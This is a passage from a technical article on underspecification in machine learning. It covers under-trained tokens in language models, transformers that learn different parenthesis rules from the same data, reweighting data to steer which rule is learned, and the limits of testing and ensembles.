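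| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 |

Typically, 0.1% to 1% of a model's vocabulary was severely under-trained. GPT-NeoX and OLMo use the same tokenizer, but only GPT-NeoX was trained on the dataset used to build it. This probably explains much of the difference between GPT-NeoX's 10 under-trained tokens and OLMo's 178.

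When Land and Bartolo gave such tokens to OpenAI models older than GPT-4o, the models often either made up text and then couldn't tell it apart from the original string, or repeated themselves endlessly.

As in the earlier example of missing tokens, training data doesn't constrain the input embedding of a token that never occurs in it, provided the input and output embedding tables are separate. Some of the confirmed tokens occur a few times in training, so the data constrains their embeddings slightly.

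Later studies report far more problem tokens, partly because they use broader tests. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) tested whether Llama-2-7B-chat could repeat each of 31,771 tokens, and the model failed on 4,743. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed at least one of the three tasks for 17% of its vocabulary, and Qwen3.8-27B for 12%. A model can miscount the letters of a common word, so these percentages don't measure how many tokens were missing from training.

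*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* examines the embeddings of GPT-oss, an OpenAI model with public weights. About 936 embeddings, belonging to reserved special tokens and certain raw bytes, have a very low norm, which suggests that these tokens never occurred in training. GPT-5, which uses the same tokenizer, replied with a Malayalam word when asked to repeat an Abkhaz one, so tokens outside this group can also cause failures.

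Tang and colleagues also cite reports of such failures in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Their repair leaves the model unchanged and replaces a faulty token with other tokens that spell the same text. Across ten models, this fixed 85% of the faulty tokens on average. In most cases, then, the models could handle the text but not the particular token that encoded it.

### Two rules that fit the same strings

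Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built a task whose training data cannot distinguish between two rules. A transformer reads a string of parentheses and accepts or rejects it. The Equal-Count rule accepts any string with as many opening as closing parentheses. The Nested rule also requires that no closing parenthesis comes before its partner. The training set of a million strings contains only strings on which the rules agree:

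| String | Equal-Count | Nested | In the training distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | accept | accept | yes |
| ((() | reject | reject | yes |
| )( | accept | reject | no |
|)(() | accept | reject | no |

Li and colleagues trained 270 networks with different seeds, depths, numbers of attention heads and amounts of weight decay. All reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings from the training distribution. On the excluded strings, most networks followed one of the two rules fairly consistently. A small third group accepted an excluded string if it began with an opening parenthesis. These networks did not use this shortcut on strings from the training distribution, where it would misclassify half of the negative examples. All of them had one layer and were trained without weight decay. The researchers suspect that the shortcut is left over from an early stage of training.

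The architecture and training settings affected which rule the networks learned. One-layer networks never learned Nested, while deeper ones could learn either rule. Weight decay favoured Equal-Count in networks with one or three layers but Nested in those with two.

### Changing the data to choose the rule

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, asked whether changing the training data can determine which rule a network learns. They rely on the fact that, among solutions with equal loss, Bayesian learning favors the one with the lower local learning coefficient.

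For each training string k, they measured its susceptibility, which is the rate at which the estimated coefficient of a solution changes when that string gets more weight. Call this aₖ for the Nested solution and bₖ for Equal-Count. To favour Nested, we want changes in weight hₖ that lower its coefficient by a small amount ε and raise the other by the same amount:

Σ aₖhₖ = −ε and Σ bₖhₖ = ε.

Many choices of hₖ satisfy both equations. If the two lists of susceptibilities are orthogonal and have the same sum of squares, the smallest choice is

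hₖ = ε(bₖ − aₖ)/Σ aₖ².

So strings that increase the complexity of Equal-Count but not of Nested should get more weight. Reversing the signs favours Equal-Count.

The strings with the largest gaps between aₖ and bₖ fell into two types. "Almost nested" strings, such as (()))), are correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" strings, such as ))()(), have two parentheses too many of one kind and spend much of their length with more closing than opening ones. Both rules reject all of these strings. Wang and Murfet generated more of each type, made two modified datasets and trained 100 networks on each, with these results:

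| Training data | Average accuracy on the excluded strings, judged by the Nested rule |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With more almost-nested strings | 0.4% |
| With more almost-equal strings | 49.7% |

With more almost-nested strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count, as Wang and Murfet had predicted. The coefficient they estimated also rose substantially for Nested networks but hardly changed for Equal-Count ones, which supported the explanation.

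The almost-equal strings worked for a different reason than planned. They were expected to raise the coefficient of Equal-Count, but the estimates fell for all the networks, most of all for those that followed Nested. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for a calculation based on infinitesimal changes.

The original distribution already included strings like these, so the extra ones mainly changed how often each type occurred. Such a reweighting doesn't change the exact learning coefficient of a model that fits the truth perfectly. Here it probably changed the estimate at a finite scale, although imperfect fits could also contribute.

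In a separate experiment on a language model with three million parameters, Wang and Murfet changed the weight of tokens that continue a phrase repeated from earlier in the text. The attention heads that copy such continuations barely formed when the weight was zero, and formed sooner when it was doubled or quadrupled.

These experiments are small, and the theory describes Bayesian learning rather than gradient descent. But the experiments show that data on which two solutions agree can still influence which one training finds.

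### Free directions, noise and changed answers

Poor or inconsistent results on new inputs can come from free directions, noise from finite samples, or a change in the correct answer.

A finite training set gives imprecise estimates even of parameters that the full support would determine. A finite test set can also make equally good networks look different, because they make mistakes on different examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this test-set noise from real differences between networks. It reports fine-tuning the smaller and larger versions of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller version, but the paper estimates that it would have been only 0.21 with an unlimited test set. For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Test-set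 noise thus accounted for most of the variation among the smaller networks but little of it among the larger ones.

D'Amour and colleagues checked for this kind of noise by estimating how much the scores would vary if mistakes were randomly distributed among the networks. The scores varied by about that much on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but by more on ObjectNet. Among copies of a skin-condition classifier, the variation was largely consistent with noise on one skin type but seemed more systematic on another.

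A separate problem arises when the best way to predict the label changes between training and use. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks were useful evidence in the training images, but would be missing if the classifier saw patients before a doctor did. The classifier would then fail even if the training data had fully determined the model.

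Comparing repeated training runs helps to rule out a change in the correct answers as the only reason models score differently on new data. Models that give the same outputs on a test set get the same score, whatever the correct answers are. For example, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from genetic data, each using different representatives from groups of nearly redundant variants. The predictors had similar errors on British test data, but their errors varied much more on people outside the mainly British training population. The relationship between genes and eye pressure may also differ between the populations, but that wouldn't explain why the predictors disagree.

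The parentheses experiments isolate free directions best. Their training labels contain no noise, the excluded strings never occur in training, and either rule gives a legitimate answer for those strings. With 1,000 test strings, sampling noise has a standard deviation of at most 1.6 percentage points, far less than the gap between the two groups of networks. Tokens never seen in training also isolate free directions well when the input table is separate from the output table.

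The city experiment comes close. Its fine-tuning data contain no mixed questions and the definition of the angle never changes, but the pretraining losses were not exactly equal, and networks with lower loss tended to do slightly better. The results for BERT and for photographs are harder to interpret because the training data may include a few inputs like those in the harder tests, so some of the variation could come from having too few such examples rather than none.

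### Consequences for testing

If two models agree exactly on the support, testing their outputs there cannot distinguish them. Even when they agree only approximately, such a test may reveal little about how they differ elsewhere, as in the city experiment, where pretraining loss was only weakly linked to generalisation.

Examining the networks' internals on the same inputs can help predict how they behave elsewhere. Li and colleagues found attention heads that track where a string violates the nesting condition. Networks that had such heads when run on ordinary strings usually followed Nested on the excluded ones. But some of these heads worked against the rule they predicted, so the correlation across networks doesn't explain how each one works. In the city experiment, Yang and Park penalised changes to the internal representation during fine-tuning. Accuracy on same-group questions then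 ranged from 10% to 86%, and its correlation with accuracy on mixed questions was 0.67, compared with 0.51 without the penalty.

Broader data remove a free direction only if moving along it changes the model's output on the new inputs. For the quadratic, more observations at −0.1 and 0.1 don't remove the free direction, but a single noiseless observation at 0 does. Similarly, no amount of text without a given token will train that token's input embedding.

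When a network sees the relevant data can matter too. Yang and Park pretrained some networks on text that never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere, and none of 30 fine-tuning runs generalised to mixed questions. Adding the missing relations after pretraining didn't help in any of 25 further runs. When the pretraining text included them from the start, 62 of 278 networks generalised at least somewhat, but the rest still failed.

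Disagreement within an ensemble, a group of separately trained models, can reveal predictions that the training data doesn't determine, as it did for the ResNet-50 copies on ObjectNet. But the models have to differ in ways that the training data leaves open and that affect those predictions. Ten fine-tunings of one pretrained city network would miss much of the variation between pretraining seeds, but for BERT, fine-tuning the same pretrained weights was enough to produce very different networks.

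Agreement within an ensemble is weaker evidence than disagreement. Copies of the two-point quadratic that all start from zero coefficients agree everywhere, although the data don't determine their predictions outside the two points. The 100 networks trained with extra almost-nested strings agreed almost completely on the excluded strings, yet Nested would have fitted their training data equally well. Weight decay could also make copies agree on unseen tokens by shrinking those tokens' embeddings towards zero in every copy.

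Complexity measured on the training distribution is also a limited test of how a network behaves elsewhere. Wang and Murfet got different estimates of the learning coefficient for the same 15 trained networks when they changed the dataset used for the measurement. In a model with a separate input table, the embedding of a never-seen token contributes nothing to the Jacobian on training text, so a low effective dimension on that text gives no reason to expect sensible behaviour when a user types the token. The learning coefficient did help predict which rule training would favour, but only after Wang and Murfet had identified both rules and found networks that followed each. It did not indicate which rule a user would want on the excluded strings.
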